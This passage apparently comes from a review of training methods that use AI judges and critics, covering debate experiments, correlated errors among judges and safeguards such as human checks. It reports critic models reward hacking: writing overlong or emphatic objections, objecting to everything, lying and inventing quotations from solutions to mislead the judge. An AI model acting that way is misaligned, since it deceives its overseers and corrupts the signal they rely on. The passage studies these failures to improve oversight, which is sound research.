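The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its objections grew long and it won almost every debate. In a post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and objected to trivial ambiguities in the question. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward favoured objecting to everything. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie as long as the solver's first response improves. That is reasonable if the judge detects most of the lies, but a judge that misses them would penalise correct solutions.

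Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker by limiting it to fewer than 50 words and allowing it no hidden reasoning. Reward hacking came sooner, and the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the objection restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge. Early tests with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply.

In preliminary tests, adding a second model as a critic without training it along with the solver gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. The paper also cites a similar debate experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

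These results all come from problems with a definite answer. On a matter of taste or a complex document, a judge may be worse at telling a sound objection from one that is only persuasive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a stronger judge in place of true answers when testing on such tasks, though that judge could share the training judge's errors.

### Which differences between judges matter

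Using judges with different random seeds or from different model families makes their errors less alike, but not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between families in a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online products. By Kohli's formula, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes at a correlation of 0.53, and 2.9 at 0.34. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a few judges from different families can be worth using. Adding a stronger judge may not make the errors more varied, since weak and strong judges made a similar mix of errors when marking rubrics.

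Adding information has the most direct support from training, where known answers for a small share of prompts prevented a collapse that four judges from different families had not. Changing the task can help just as much, as when a judge solves the problem before judging someone else's answer, but so far the evidence comes mainly from short maths problems. The detector and the vision-language judge also did different tasks, and their errors still overlapped.

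An opposed incentive has improved training in one substantial set of experiments, and only with limits on the critic. No study has compared all these options with the same policy, judge and task, so their relative value is uncertain. Pictures seldom have a single right answer to reveal or work out, so the best-supported safeguard for them is to have people check some of the outputs the judges score highest.
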